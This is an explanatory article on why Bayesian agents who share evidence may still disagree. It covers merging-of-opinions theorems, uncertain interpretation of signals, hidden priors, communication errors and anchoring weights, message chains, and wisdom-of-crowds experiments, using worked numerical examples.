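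Martins used Bayes' theorem to find a plausible rule of interaction, which his agents then follow "in a dumb way". He doesn't present them as ideal reasoners, and he adds that people can't do the full calculation either, because they would need a model of every other speaker. On this view, the rules describe how people might behave, and forgetting and double counting could make the rules more realistic. That would have to be checked against real conversations, and Martins acknowledges that models of this kind need more testing.

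## Can Bayesians who see the same evidence disagree for ever?

Enough shared evidence can bring people to agree whatever they believed at first, but only if they also agree closely enough on what the evidence means. Seeing the same evidence should prevent the kind of division that arises when people distrust one another and each camp discounts the other's evidence. Economists have often justified the common prior by arguing that enough shared experience will produce this agreement.

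### Merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known optimistic result in 1962. Suppose Mia and Noah watch the same endless series of coin flips. Mia starts with a flat prior over the coin's bias, so her estimate for heads is 50%. Noah starts at 90%, as if he had already seen 90 heads in 100 flips. If 60% of the flips land heads, their estimates are 60.0% and 62.7% after 1,000 flips, and 60.00% and 60.03% after 100,000.

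The theorem requires some agreement about what is possible. If Mia gives probability zero to every event to which Noah gives probability zero, a condition called absolute continuity, she is certain that their opinions will merge. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, the condition can hold in one direction only. If it also holds in reverse, Noah is certain of merging too. Merging is a demanding standard because the largest gap between their probabilities, across all future events, must shrink to zero.

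The condition fails if Mia is certain that the coin is fair and Noah is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both think any finite sequence of flips is possible. But Mia is sure that the share of heads will approach 50% in the long run, and Noah gives that outcome zero probability. Their estimates for the next flip stay at 50% and 60% for ever, because each gave zero probability to any other bias.

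Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* analyses the cases in between. Suppose Noah has a flat prior over the coin's bias, which gives every exact value, including 1/2, a probability of zero. Mia gives a 30% probability to the coin being exactly fair and spreads the other 70% evenly over all possible biases. Their theorem implies that Mia should give a 70% probability to the two opinions merging and a 30% probability to them polarising, meaning that the largest gap between her probabilities and Noah's approaches 1.

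Mia and Noah disagree completely only about whether the coin is exactly fair, which no finite number of flips could settle. If it is, Mia becomes almost certain of that and Noah never does, but both will put the chance of heads on the next flip very close to 50%.

Nielsen and Stewart mainly challenge the theorem's assumption that people agree on what has probability zero. They argue that rationality doesn't require this agreement. When a quantity can take any value in a continuous range, everyone has to give probability zero to some possibilities, and no general principle determines which ones.

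### One frequency, two explanations

People may still disagree about the question they care about even when their opinions about future evidence merge. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) studies two people who see the same endless sequence of signals but are unsure how the signals relate to the truth.

For example, suppose an urn contains either 70% red balls or 70% blue balls. An assistant repeatedly draws a ball, writes down "R" or "B", and puts the ball back. Mia and Noah see only the notes. They both think there is a 10% chance that the assistant has the code backwards and writes "R" for blue and "B" for red. Mia starts out 90% sure that the urn is mostly red, and Noah only 10% sure.

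If 70% of the notes say "R", there are two possible explanations. The urn may be mostly red and the code correct, or the urn may be mostly blue and the code backwards. Both predict exactly the same notes, so a million more would not help. All that Mia and Noah can use is their opinion that the code is nine times as likely to be correct as backwards. This multiplies Mia's odds from 9 to 81, and Noah's from 1/9 to 1:

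| | Mia's probability that the urn is mostly red | Noah's |
|---|---|---|
| Before any notes | 90% | 10% |
| If 70% of the notes say "R" | 98.8% | 50% |
| If 30% of the notes say "R" | 50% | 1.2% |

Before the first draw, Mia and Noah can predict that their beliefs about the urn will end up 49 percentage points apart. They will still agree on the chance that the next note says "R", as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem implies.

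In general, let A and B be the two possible answers. After endless signals, a person's odds for A are

final odds = prior odds × f(frequency, if A is true) ÷ f(frequency, if B is true)

where f is the probability density that the person originally gave to the observed frequency. If neither density is zero, the whole endless sequence multiplies the odds by a finite number. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that people consider every frequency possible under both answers, and prove three results:

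- Nobody becomes certain of the truth, and everyone's final opinion still depends on their prior.
- Two people who interpret the signals alike but start with different opinions never agree, and are certain of this in advance.
- If two people would interpret every possible frequency differently, there are starting opinions from which their disagreement is certain to grow.

To see how disagreement can grow, suppose Mia and Noah both start at 50% for the mostly red urn, but Noah thinks there is a 60% chance that the code is backwards. If 70% of the notes say "R", Mia moves to 90% and Noah to 40%. If 30% of them say "R", Mia moves to 10% and Noah to 60%. They agree about the urn at the start, but know that they will end up 50 points apart.

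This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, which assumes a common prior. Mia and Noah can know each other's final opinions exactly and still disagree. In the model, they learn only from the signals, not from each other's opinions.

Disagreement can last when people are unsure which answer the evidence favours. If Mia and Noah were certain that most of the notes would match the urn's main colour, they would both learn the truth, even if they had no idea how large that majority would be. One might object that people usually know which answer the evidence favours.

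Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, respond with the example of a university president who is considering a promotion. A department chair tells her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers by the candidate in that journal would impress her, and five would impress her more, but 2,000 would make her doubt the chair's description of the journal. Similarly, nuclear residue at three sites suggests a secret weapons programme, while residue across the whole country suggests that the measurements are wrong. Both examples make it plausible that people stop trusting evidence when it becomes too extreme. They are less persuasive about moderate frequencies, which the model also allows people to interpret in either direction.

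### When a little doubt matters

In the urn example, a tiny doubt about the code causes only a tiny disagreement. If the chance of a backwards code were one in a million and 70% of the notes said "R", Noah's estimate would rise from 10% to 99.999%. A tiny doubt can matter much more when two people expect different frequencies.

Suppose either A or B is true, and Mia and Noah both start by giving each a 50% chance. Mia expects a signal to appear 90% of the time if A is true and 10% of the time if B is true. Noah expects 60% and 40%. Both accept that their expectations might be somewhat off.

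If A is true and Mia's expectation is right, the signal will appear 90% of the time. Noah then knows that he was wrong, either by 30 points if A is true or by 50 points if B is true. How far he moves towards A depends on how much less plausible he finds the larger error. That depends on the tails of his uncertainty, meaning how quickly his probability density falls as errors get larger:

| Width of Noah's uncertainty | His final probability for A, with normal tails | With thick tails |
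|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 88% | 69% |
| 10 points | 99.97% | 72% |
| 5 points | Almost 100% | 73% |
| 1 point | Almost 100% | 74% |

The width of the normal curve is its standard deviation. The thick-tailed curve is a Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which looks like a bell but falls much more slowly far from the centre. Its width is its scale parameter.

Under a narrow normal curve, an error of 50 points is far less likely than one of 30, so Noah concludes that A is true. Under a narrow thick-tailed curve, the larger error is only about 2.8 times less likely, and narrowing the curve further barely changes that ratio. Noah was almost certain that neither error would occur, but now that one has, he can't confidently say which.

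Mia can foresee this. She is nearly certain that the frequency will be close to 90% or 10%, so she expects to learn the truth herself and expects Noah to remain unsure. Noah expects the opposite. In their 2006 paper, Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general result for people who expect different frequencies. Their disagreement vanishes as the doubt does if the density falls off like a normal or exponential curve, but a substantial disagreement remains if it falls off like a power of the distance, as in the Pareto and Student's t-distributions. It is hard to see how anyone could tell which kind of doubt they have, because the two differ mainly in the probabilities of events that are extremely unlikely under both.

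The 2016 paper goes further and shows that in every model where people agree because they have no such doubts, some form of vanishingly small doubt would destroy the agreement, even if both people expect the same frequencies. But it also shows that opinions can be very close for a long time before they diverge. A limited number of signals gives only a rough estimate of the frequency, and people who disagree about how to interpret fine differences may still interpret a rough estimate the same way. Real people never see endless evidence, so they may spend their whole lives in near agreement.

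### One report, different conclusions

A single piece of evidence can also push people apart. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gives an example in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*. A Mr N announces on television that a common drug is unsafe. Three viewers agree that he would certainly say so if it were true. They disagree about how likely he would be to say so if the drug were safe:

| Viewer | Chance of the announcement if the drug is safe | Probability that it is safe, before | After |
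|---|---|---|---|
| A, who trusts Mr N | 1% | 90% | 8.3% |
| B, who thinks him hasty | 30% | 10% | 3.2% |
| C, who thinks him a troublemaker | 99% | 90% | 89.9% |

A, B and C all applied Bayes' theorem correctly to the same report. A and C held the same opinion of the drug before the report and are now more than 80 points apart. A and B had disagreed sharply and are now close together.

Jaynes's viewers all move in the same direction, though C hardly moves. Two people move in opposite directions when one thinks the evidence is more likely if a claim is true and the other thinks it is more likely if the claim is false. Nielsen and Stewart show that this condition is necessary and sufficient for shared evidence to polarise two Bayesians about a claim.

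They give an example in which nobody distrusts the source. Two polling experts forecast an election with four candidates. Candidates 1 and 2 belong to the first party, and candidates 3 and 4 to the second. The first expert gives the candidates chances of 1/6, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/4, and the second gives them 1/2, 1/12, 1/4 and 1/6. The first expert therefore puts the first party's chance of winning at 42%, and the second puts it at 58%. Then candidates 1 and 3 win their primaries. The first expert thinks the first party has chosen its weaker candidate and lowers its chance to 33%, while the second thinks it has chosen its stronger one and raises its chance to 67%.

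Such a split can get worse when people forget how their beliefs are connected. In an example from *Dimensionality and Disagreement* (Loh and Phelan, 2018), a liberal and a conservative watch news reports that the country is weakening under a conservative government. The liberal blames the government, and the conservative blames biased media.

Suppose a bad report appears only if the country is weak and the media truthful, or if the country is strong and the media biased. The liberal starts out 80% sure that the country is weak and, independently, 80% sure that the media are truthful. The conservative gives each claim 20%. After one bad report, the liberal is 94% sure that the country is weak and the media truthful, while the conservative is 94% sure that the country is strong and the media biased. A full Bayesian would remember that the first report showed the two claims to be either both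 true or both false, so a second bad report would change nothing.

Loh and Phelan's agents store only a separate probability for each of two claims, which they treat as unrelated. After a second bad report, they would be 99.6% sure. In the paper's model, other signals distinguish the two explanations, so full Bayesians would eventually learn the truth. If ambiguous signals are common enough, the simpler agents may never learn it and can end up certain of opposite answers.

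### Scientists who share all their data

Researchers could try to solve the problem by discussing how to interpret their evidence. Michelini, Osorio and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific Disagreements and the Diagnosticity of Evidence*, simulated communities that do this under bounded confidence. The simulated researchers all see every result. Their hypothesis is true, so half of the data points are "ones". If it were false, the proportion would be higher, for example 60%. The researchers all know the second figure but start with different estimates of the first.

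Each researcher estimates what share of the data points would be ones if the hypothesis were true. After each experiment, researchers update their confidence in the hypothesis. They then average their estimates with those of colleagues whose estimates and confidence are both close enough to their own, and reinterpret all the data so far. Suppose Wilma correctly estimates the share at 50%, while Luke estimates 30% and Heidi 70%. All three start out 50% confident in the hypothesis, and half of the data points are ones. Luke and Heidi take this as evidence against the hypothesis, since 50% is closer to the 60% expected from a false hypothesis than to what either of them expected from a true one.

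With 10 data points, Wilma's confidence rises to 55%, and Luke's and Heidi's falls to 34%. If they listen to anyone within 30 points on both measures, Luke and Heidi each talk to Wilma and move to 40% and 60%. They are then close enough to talk to each other, and after another round all three are at 50%. With 100 data points, Wilma is 88.5% confident after the first experiment, while Luke and Heidi are at 0.1%. The three remain divided because Wilma is too far from Luke and Heidi for them to listen to her, and those two still interpret the data too differently to talk to each other.

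Michelini and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of 50 researchers. Larger experiments made polarisation more likely, and most of the effect appeared between 5 and 25 data points. But the effect was strong only when researchers listened to those whose interpretations were within roughly 20 to 40 points of their own. Smaller experiments also took longer to settle the question, and occasionally led everyone to the wrong answer. Discussion helped partly because the researchers' initial interpretations were set to be right on average.

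Without that advantage, sharing interpretations can do harm. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, study people who share both their beliefs and their ideas of what evidence each hypothesis predicts. The people revise these ideas only by talking to each other, never by checking them against data. In one scenario, they watch hospital admissions to judge whether a vaccine works. Some expect a working vaccine to keep almost every vaccinated person out of hospital, so they count a vaccine that protects well but imperfectly as a failure.

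These ideas converge on a shared interpretation that depends mostly on the most influential people. The whole population then becomes confident of whichever hypothesis best fits the data under that interpretation. If influential people have an unrealistic standard, everyone may reject a vaccine that they would have accepted if they had shared only their beliefs. Influential people who interpret the evidence accurately can also lead a population to the right conclusion when it would otherwise have reached the wrong one.

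### When nobody can see the other's prior

Agents with different priors can still learn from each other's reports if they know each other's priors. The economists Rajiv Sethi and Muhamet Yildiz have studied agents who don't know them, and who therefore can't tell how much of a report reflects evidence.

Suppose Mia and Noah want to know the weight of a crate. Before weighing it, Mia expects 90 kg and Noah 110 kg, both with a standard deviation of 10 kg. Each then uses a separate scale whose errors also have a standard deviation of 10 kg. Both scales show 100 kg, so Mia reports 95 kg and Noah reports 105 kg.

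If they knew each other's priors, each could work out that the other's scale had shown 100. Mia would move to 96.7 and Noah to 103.3, and the remaining gap would come entirely from their priors. Suppose instead that each knows only that people's priors for such crates are unrelated and centred on 100 kg, with a standard deviation of 10 kg. Mia can't tell whether Noah's 105 reflects a heavy reading or a high prior. If his prior was the average of 100, his scale must have shown 110. But his prior could have been higher or lower, so she gives the 110 only half the weight of a reading she could see. She moves to 98, and by the same reasoning Noah moves to 102.

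Their estimates then stop changing. Noah could have calculated Mia's 98 from the first two reports, so it gives him no new information, and the same is true for her. Neither ever learns that both scales showed 100. They end up closer together than if they had known each other's priors, because each treats part of the other's prior as evidence.

A second round would help if their priors were correlated. Mia would then use her own prior to guess Noah's, so she would weight her prior and her reading differently in her second report than in her first. Noah could work out both her prior and her reading from the two reports.

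Loh and Phelan describe a 2016 model by Sethi and Yildiz in which priors are hidden and disagreement can also last because people choose which experts to consult, and may consult entirely different ones over time.

### Can rational people have different priors?

All of these disagreements begin with different priors about the question, the source or the meaning of the evidence. Harsanyi thought that rational people with the same information must have the same priors. Robin Hanson makes a weaker claim in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), that people can rationally hold different priors only if they disagree about where those priors came from.

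Suppose Mia is more optimistic than Noah about a new drug, and both accept that this is because they inherited different versions of a gene by chance. Hanson asks what Mia would think about the drug if she didn't know which version she had. He calls the probabilities she would assign then her pre-prior. Since the gene has nothing to do with the drug, learning that she had the optimistic version shouldn't make her more optimistic about it. Her actual prior therefore conflicts with her own view of how she got it.

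To keep her prior, Mia would have to believe that she would have been less optimistic only if the drug had been less promising, and that Noah's pessimism has no such connection to the drug's prospects. Noah would have to believe the reverse. If they agree closely enough about where their priors came from, they can't both be consistent and still disagree.

One possible reply is that nobody is ever in the position Hanson describes, because people don't exist before they have opinions. The economist Faruk Gul raised a similar doubt about the common prior in 1998. Acemoglu and colleagues report that he questioned whether a common prior makes sense when there was never a stage before people received their information. But Mia can ask whether her opinion depends on something irrelevant without ever having been in that position. The reply is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that everyone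 must share a prior than to the advice to distrust an opinion one attributes to luck.

Another reply is to accept the dispute about origins. Mia might think that her medical training made her a better judge of drugs, while Noah might think that it made her too trusting of them. Hanson's argument allows this, but they would then have a second disagreement to defend. Evidence about how well people with such training judge drugs could help settle it.

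Nielsen and Stewart doubt that any further requirement of rationality would bring everyone's priors close enough together. One popular candidate is the Principal Principle, which requires people to match their probabilities to any objective chances they know. Everyone who followed it would give a coin known to be fair a 50% chance of heads. But people rarely know the chances of the things they disagree about, so the principle usually leaves most of a prior unconstrained. Nielsen and Stewart conclude that Bayesians must either stop expecting shared evidence to resolve every disagreement, or find a good reason to restrict which priors are rational.

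## What do errors in communication do to consensus?

Most of the agents discussed so far hear every report exactly as the speaker gave it, but people mishear, misremember and slant what others tell them. Small errors of this kind can prevent a consensus that agents would otherwise reach, and they give agents a reason to hold on to their first estimate.

### Holding on to the first estimate

Under DeGroot's averaging rule, almost any connected group converges. Many older models of opinion change also ended in agreement, which led the psychologist Robert Abelson to ask in 1964 "what on earth one must assume" to explain communities that stay divided. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, proposed a rule that could account for both conformity and lasting conflict:

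new estimate = m × initial estimate + (1 − m) × average of the estimates heard

The weight m is between 0 and 1 and can differ from agent to agent. An agent with m = 0 follows DeGroot's rule, and one with m = 1 never changes its estimate. In the original version, the constant part stands for the circumstances that shaped a person's first opinion and continue to influence their opinion in every round.

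Suppose the three agents in a line, who measured 0, 3 and 9, follow this rule with m = 0.2. As before, each agent's average gives equal weight to its own current estimate and to each neighbour's:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| After one round | 1.2 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| After two rounds | 2.0 | 3.69 | 5.96 |
| In the long run | 2.47 | 3.71 | 5.47 |

The estimates settle without reaching consensus. Suppose everyone held the same estimate, c. An agent who started at x and gives that initial estimate weight m would then move to m × x + (1 − m) × c, which equals c only if m is zero or x equals c. Friedkin (2015), in *The Problem of Social Control and Coordination of Complex Systems in Sociology*, uses this argument to show that two agents can't reach consensus if they start from different estimates and both keep some weight on them. Unlike bounded confidence,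 the rule explains lasting disagreement among agents who stay in contact. According to *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), estimates in a connected network always settle under rules of this kind if the agents give some weight to their initial estimates.

A Bayesian has no reason to follow such a rule. An agent's current estimate already includes its first measurement, so adding the measurement again in every round is double counting.

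### When agents choose their own weights

Banerjee and Compte (2022), in *Consensus and Disagreement*, ask whether agents would nevertheless choose to keep some hold on their first estimate. Each agent in their model starts with an independent measurement and chooses a value of m and a speed, the share of the way it moves in each round. It must use the same rule for many different questions, and it aims to minimize the expected squared error of its long-run estimate. They look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own rule. They assume only that experience pushes people towards rules that work, not that people calculate the best rule.

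If agents hear each other perfectly, they all choose m = 0. If they all chose a positive m instead, each agent's long-run estimate and the average it hears from its neighbours would both combine its own measurement with a mixture of everyone else's, but in different proportions. Since the agent chose the best proportions, its estimate would be more accurate than that average, and therefore more accurate than at least one other agent's estimate, which is impossible for the least accurate agent.

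The agents also choose speeds that lead them to the pooled estimate. In the line, B has too much influence if everyone moves at the same speed. Suppose instead A and C each move 30% of the way towards B's estimate, while B moves 60% of the way towards the average of theirs. After one round, the estimates are 0.9, 3.9 and 7.2. Their sum is still 12 and stays 12 in every later round, so all three agents end at 4.

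### How a small error grows

Suppose that Ines and Jon each weigh a crate and get 100 kg, but Ines hears every report as 1 kg higher than it is. They use pure averaging, and in each round they both move halfway towards what they hear. In the first round, Ines hears 101 kg and moves to 100.5, while Jon stays at 100. In the second, she moves to 100.75 and he moves to 100.25. Both estimates then keep rising by 0.25 kg per round. Jon moves up because his estimate is 0.5 kg below Ines's, and she moves up because she hears his as 0.5 kg above hers. After 400 rounds, they both think the crate weighs about 200 kg.

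Ines makes the same error every time, which Banerjee and Compte call a persistent error. They prove that under pure averaging, such errors drive everyone's estimates towards infinity unless the agents' errors, weighted by influence and speed, cancel exactly.

Keeping some weight, m, on the first estimate stops the drift. If Ines and Jon both use m = 0.1, they settle at 104.7 and 104.3 kg. If they use m = 0.01, they settle near 150 kg. The 1 kg error grows by a factor of roughly 1/(2m), so a very small m is almost as bad as m = 0.

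Everyone's estimates settle if at least one agent has a positive m. But if only Ines's m were positive, Jon's measurement would eventually have no effect on either of their estimates, and they would lose half of their evidence. Jon therefore does better by giving his own measurement some weight too. Banerjee and Compte show that if the errors have variance v, in units where each initial measurement has variance 1, any m below v/(1 + v) is a mistake whatever the others do.

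### Why a cube root

In equilibrium, agents choose a much larger m than this minimum. When v is small, m is proportional to the cube root of v, which is easy to see with two agents.

If both agents use the same small m, each agent's long-run estimate gives its own measurement a weight of 1/(2 − m), or about 1/2 + m/4. The rest of the weight goes to the other agent's measurement, which arrives with an accumulated error of variance e. The best weight on one's own measurement is (1 + e)/(2 + e), or about 1/2 + e/4, so the best m is roughly equal to e.

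But e itself depends on m. Each time information travels from one agent to the other and back, it picks up both agents' errors, which have a combined variance of 2v. These errors build up over many round trips until they are about 1/m times as large, so e is about 2v/m². Setting m equal to this gives m³ = 2v, or

m ≈ (2v)^(1/3)

In larger networks the constant is different, but m is still proportional to the cube root of the error variance, so it falls slowly as communication improves. Reducing the error variance by a factor of 1,000 reduces m only by a factor of ten.

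Holding on to first estimates then causes more disagreement than the hearing errors themselves. Suppose two agents' scales have errors with a standard deviation of 10 kg, and their hearing errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 kg. Each agent chooses to give its own measurement a weight of m = 0.056. The hearing errors alone would leave a typical gap of about 0.07 kg between their final estimates, while the weight on their own measurements leaves one of about 0.4 kg.

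### Too little disagreement

Agents who choose m for their own benefit still choose less than would be best for the group. For two agents, the group's best m is roughly the fourth root of 4v, which gives these results:

| Hearing error, as a share of measurement error (standard deviations) | m that each agent chooses | m that would be best for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 5.6% | 13% |
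| 10% | 23% | 35% |

If an agent raises m slightly above the value that is best for itself, it loses almost nothing, because small changes near an optimum have little effect. The other agents gain, partly because errors accumulate less. They also get more useful reports from the agent, which now contain more of its own measurement and less of what it heard from everyone else.

In the 1% case, the agents lose a little accuracy. If each scale has an error variance of 100, perfect pooling would give a variance of 50. The agents reach about 51.4 with the m they choose and would reach about 50.5 with the best m.

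The cost can be much higher when people talk mostly within their own group. Banerjee and Compte consider two large, separate groups, which they compare to the social networks of Democrats and Republicans in the United States. Each group is a star, with one central agent who averages the members' estimates and reports the result back to them. In a large group, the members' own hearing errors cancel out on average, but everyone receives the central agent's error. With the same scales and hearing errors of 0.1 kg, the typical gaps are:

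| m | Between two members of the same group | Between the two groups' averages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 kg | 1.3 kg |
| 2% | 0.3 kg | 6.9 kg |

With a lower m, members of each group agree more closely with one another, but the two groups drift much further apart. The members' average error is lowest when the gaps within groups and the gap between them are about equal. Agreement within a group is poor evidence that the group is right, because a low m produces both the agreement and the drift. Banerjee and Compte add that the result also holds when some links join the groups, as long as these are a vanishingly small share of all links.

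The case for a positive m depends on the agents having few rules to choose from. Two agents could do better if one combined the first report it heard with its own measurement and then ignored later reports, while the other adopted the first agent's estimate. Errors would then not pass back and forth between them. Banerjee and Compte object that this plan is hard to extend to a large network, because every agent would have to know its role. It also fails if messages get lost or arrive in an unexpected order, since an agent can't tell whether the first report it hears already includes its own measurement. A constant m doesn't depend on the order in which agents speak.

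Moving more slowly is also no substitute for a positive m. If agents make a new random error in each round, slow movement lets these errors average out, but the errors still accumulate without limit if everyone uses m = 0.

### Messages that pass through many people

Errors can also destroy information when agents never hear their own reports again. *Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2018) gives the example of a tweet that invited people to watch a "street style shooting" for a commercial in London. Within minutes, other users had turned it into a warning about gunfire.

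Jackson and colleagues study this problem in a 2026 paper, with a model like the children's game of telephone. The truth is either 1 or 0, which could stand for avocados being good or bad for cholesterol. Independent sources each observe the truth, and their messages pass from person to person until they reach a learner. At every step, including the source's own observation, a message may flip from "good" to "bad" or the reverse. The learner is a perfect Bayesian who knows how far each message has travelled.

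If messages flip with the same probability in both directions, the chance that a message is correct after t steps is

(1 + (1 − 2 × flip rate)^t) ÷ 2

A message can be correct after several flips, because a second flip reverses the first. But with each step, the message depends less on the truth and more on chance. For a flip rate of 10%:

| Steps | Chance that a message is right | Messages needed for the majority to be right 95% of the time |
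|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3 |
| 5 | 66% | 23 |
| 10 | 55% | About 230 |
| 20 | 50.6% | About 20,000 |

A learner who knows the flip rates can therefore make up for any distance with enough independent sources. The number needed grows exponentially with distance, by a factor of about 1.6 per step in this example. If people also drop half of the messages at each step, the factor doubles to about 3.1.

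These distances and error rates are plausible for online messages. Jackson and colleagues cite a study of viral posts in which people shared one post more than 470,000 times and changed it about 11% of the time. Most wording changes probably don't reverse a message's meaning, so the rate of reversals may be much lower.

### When the learner doesn't know which way messages flip

The learner's position is much worse if messages may flip more often in one direction than in the other. After many steps, the share of messages that say "good" approaches

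rate of flips to "good" ÷ (rate of flips to "good" + rate of flips to "bad")

whether avocados are good or not. The truth still shifts the share slightly, but the shift shrinks exponentially with distance. A small bias in how people retell messages can produce the same shift.

Suppose that avocados are good and messages flip 10% of the time in each direction. A learner with infinitely many sources would know exactly what share of the messages say "good". But avocados might instead be bad, and people might be more inclined to flip messages to "good". If the two flip rates still add up to 20%, the following rates would produce exactly the same share:

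| Steps | Share that say "good" | Flips to "good" if avocados are bad | Flips to "bad" if avocados are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5 | 66% | 19.7% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 55% | 12.4% | 7.6% |
| 20 | 50.6% | 10.2% | 9.8% |

If avocados were bad, no flip rates below a half could explain the messages after one step. Explaining them after five steps would require an extreme bias, but after twenty it would require a bias so slight that hardly anyone could rule it out.

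For example, suppose the learner knows that the rates add up to 20%, and considers every rate of flips to "good" between 9% and 11% equally likely. If messages pass through ten steps, she can learn the truth. After twenty steps, a rate of 10.2% is as plausible as 10%, so even infinitely many messages don't change her belief. Jackson and colleagues prove that this happens for any continuous range of possible biases, however narrow, if the chain is long enough. A narrower range lets her learn from somewhat longer chains.

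As with the urn whose colour code might be backwards, two explanations fit the same frequency. In the urn example people doubted what the original evidence meant, whereas here the sources can be excellent and people doubt only what happens to the messages on the way.

The number of messages can also be informative. If people pass on exciting results more often than dull ones, a researcher who hears little about a heavily studied topic can infer that most of the results were dull. This inference also fails at long distances if the learner is unsure of the relative flip rates, because a small change in those rates has a larger effect than the truth on the number of messages that survive.

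Learners can avoid the problem if they hear messages from several distances and know the distance of each. In the example, the share of messages that say "good" falls from 55.4% at ten steps to 54.3% at eleven. In the alternative case that gives the same share at ten steps, where avocados are bad, it would rise to 56.7%. The share always moves away from the truth as distance increases, so a learner with enough messages can work out whether avocados are good without knowing the flip rates.

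Most people can't tell how many times a message has been retold before it reaches them. Jackson and colleagues suggested in the earlier paper that messaging platforms limit how many times a message can be passed on. A platform that doesn't track this could limit how many people a user can forward a message to, as WhatsApp has done. If everyone forwards a message to ten others, each step reaches ten times as many people as the last, so most recipients are far from the source. With a limit of two, a larger share of the messages people see have been passed on only a few times.

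### Disagreement between near and far

In the model, agents with a common prior can also end up disagreeing. Suppose a health scientist is two steps from the original research and her neighbour is thirty steps from it. Both start out 50% confident that avocados are good, have access to a vast number of sources, and are slightly unsure which way messages tend to flip. The scientist becomes almost certain of the truth, while her neighbour stays near 50%. Neither has made a mistake, and more messages from the same distances would not bring them to agreement.

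Aumann's theorem doesn't apply, because the two agents' probabilities are not common knowledge. Jackson and colleagues add that even if the agents discuss their beliefs, any noise in the discussion prevents common knowledge, so the agents can still disagree.

That is true, but it doesn't show that much disagreement would survive a direct conversation. If the neighbour knew that the scientist was almost certain, and had only a 10% chance of mishearing which answer she gave, hearing her say "good" would raise his confidence to about 90%. Similarly, Pawlowitsch and colleagues' result about nearly common knowledge shows that small failures of common knowledge allow only small differences. The model can explain a large and lasting disagreement only if distant agents can't reach those near the sources, or can't recognise them.

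### Defence or ignorance

Lasting disagreement means very different things in the two models. Banerjee and Compte's agents could eliminate most of their disagreement by lowering m, but their estimates would get worse. Their disagreement is a side effect of a useful defence against error, and the group would benefit from somewhat more of it. Jackson and colleagues' distant learners keep their prior because the messages that reach them contain almost no information about the truth.

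The models also predict different patterns of disagreement. Under Banerjee and Compte's rule, people's final estimates lean towards their own first measurements, so two people at the same place in a network can still disagree. In the message model, estimates vary with people's distance from the sources, and the estimates of people far away remain close to the shared prior.

More accurate communication would help in both cases. Banerjee and Compte's agents would also do better if they relied more on their own measurements. Jackson and colleagues' distant learners have no measurements of their own, so they need shorter chains or better knowledge of how people distort what they pass on.

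## What have experiments with people and language models found?

Researchers test theories of consensus by asking a group a question with a known answer, letting members see one another's estimates, and recording how they revise their own. People's estimates usually move closer together. Whether they also move closer to the truth depends largely on who revises the most and how far apart the initial estimates are.

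### Closer together, but not much closer to the truth

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues studied 144 students in Zurich in groups of 12. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions about geography and crime, such as how densely populated Switzerland is. They answered each question five times. For two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers. For another two they saw the group's average after each round, and for the remaining two they saw everyone's estimates from all earlier rounds. An estimate within 10%, 20% or 40% of the truth earned 4, 2 or 1 points, so conforming earned nothing in itself.

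When students saw either kind of information about other people's answers, their estimates moved much closer together, but the error of the group's combined estimate barely fell. Without that information, both the spread and the error stayed almost the same. The students rated their confidence after their first and last estimates, and those who had seen other people's answers became more confident even though their group was hardly more accurate.

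The narrower spread can mislead someone who asks the group for advice. Suppose the true value is 200. An official who hears estimates ranging from 100 to 1,000 learns that nobody knows the answer precisely. But if the same people first see one another's estimates and then all answer between 280 and 320, she may feel sure that the value is about 300. Lorenz and colleagues found that after people saw one another's estimates, the true value tended to lie closer to the edge of the group's range.

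Seeing other people's answers improved the students' own estimates on average, even though it did little for the group's combined estimate. This follows from the squared-error formula that supports averaging. If the variance of the estimates falls while the error of their average stays the same, the members' average squared error falls by as much as the variance.

Lorenz and colleagues calculated these errors on a logarithmic scale, because most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high. For example, Switzerland's true population density was 184 people per square kilometre. The ordinary average of the first estimates was 2,644, while their geometric mean, which is based on the average of their logarithms, was 132.

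This skew may explain why the groups improved slightly when they saw the average. The ordinary average they saw was too high for all six questions and the geometric mean was always too low, so a small move towards the ordinary average brought the geometric mean closer to the truth. Someone who started at 132 and moved 2% of the way to 2,644 would reach 182, although a move of 5% would overshoot to 258. Such an improvement doesn't show that people recognised who was well informed.

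### Who moves and who stays

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested whether the shape of the network matters. They gave people tasks such as guessing how many gumballs were in a jar, and randomly assigned them to a decentralised network in which everyone had the same number of contacts, a centralised network in which some people had far more influence than others, or a control group that revised its guesses without seeing anyone else's.

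In the decentralised networks, the average estimate reliably became more accurate. In his dissertation, Becker (2018) explains that the accuracy of the centralised groups depended on whether their most influential members were accurate. DeGroot's rule predicts this dependence because it gives a central agent's first estimate a large weight in the consensus.

In the decentralised networks, the average improved because people with larger errors revised their estimates more. Averaging with equal weights would have left the group's average where it started. For example, suppose the true value is 100, and three people who can see one another's estimates start at 100, 130 and 160. If everyone moved the same share of the way towards the average of the other two, the group's average would stay at 130. If instead the person at 100 moves 20% of the way in each round and the others move 40%, the estimates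 after one round are 109, 130 and 142, which average 127. In the long run, all three settle at 122.5.

In such a group, someone who moves half as far as the others has twice as much influence on the consensus. If people are more willing to move when they know less, this works like a rough form of precision weighting, even if nobody states how certain they are.

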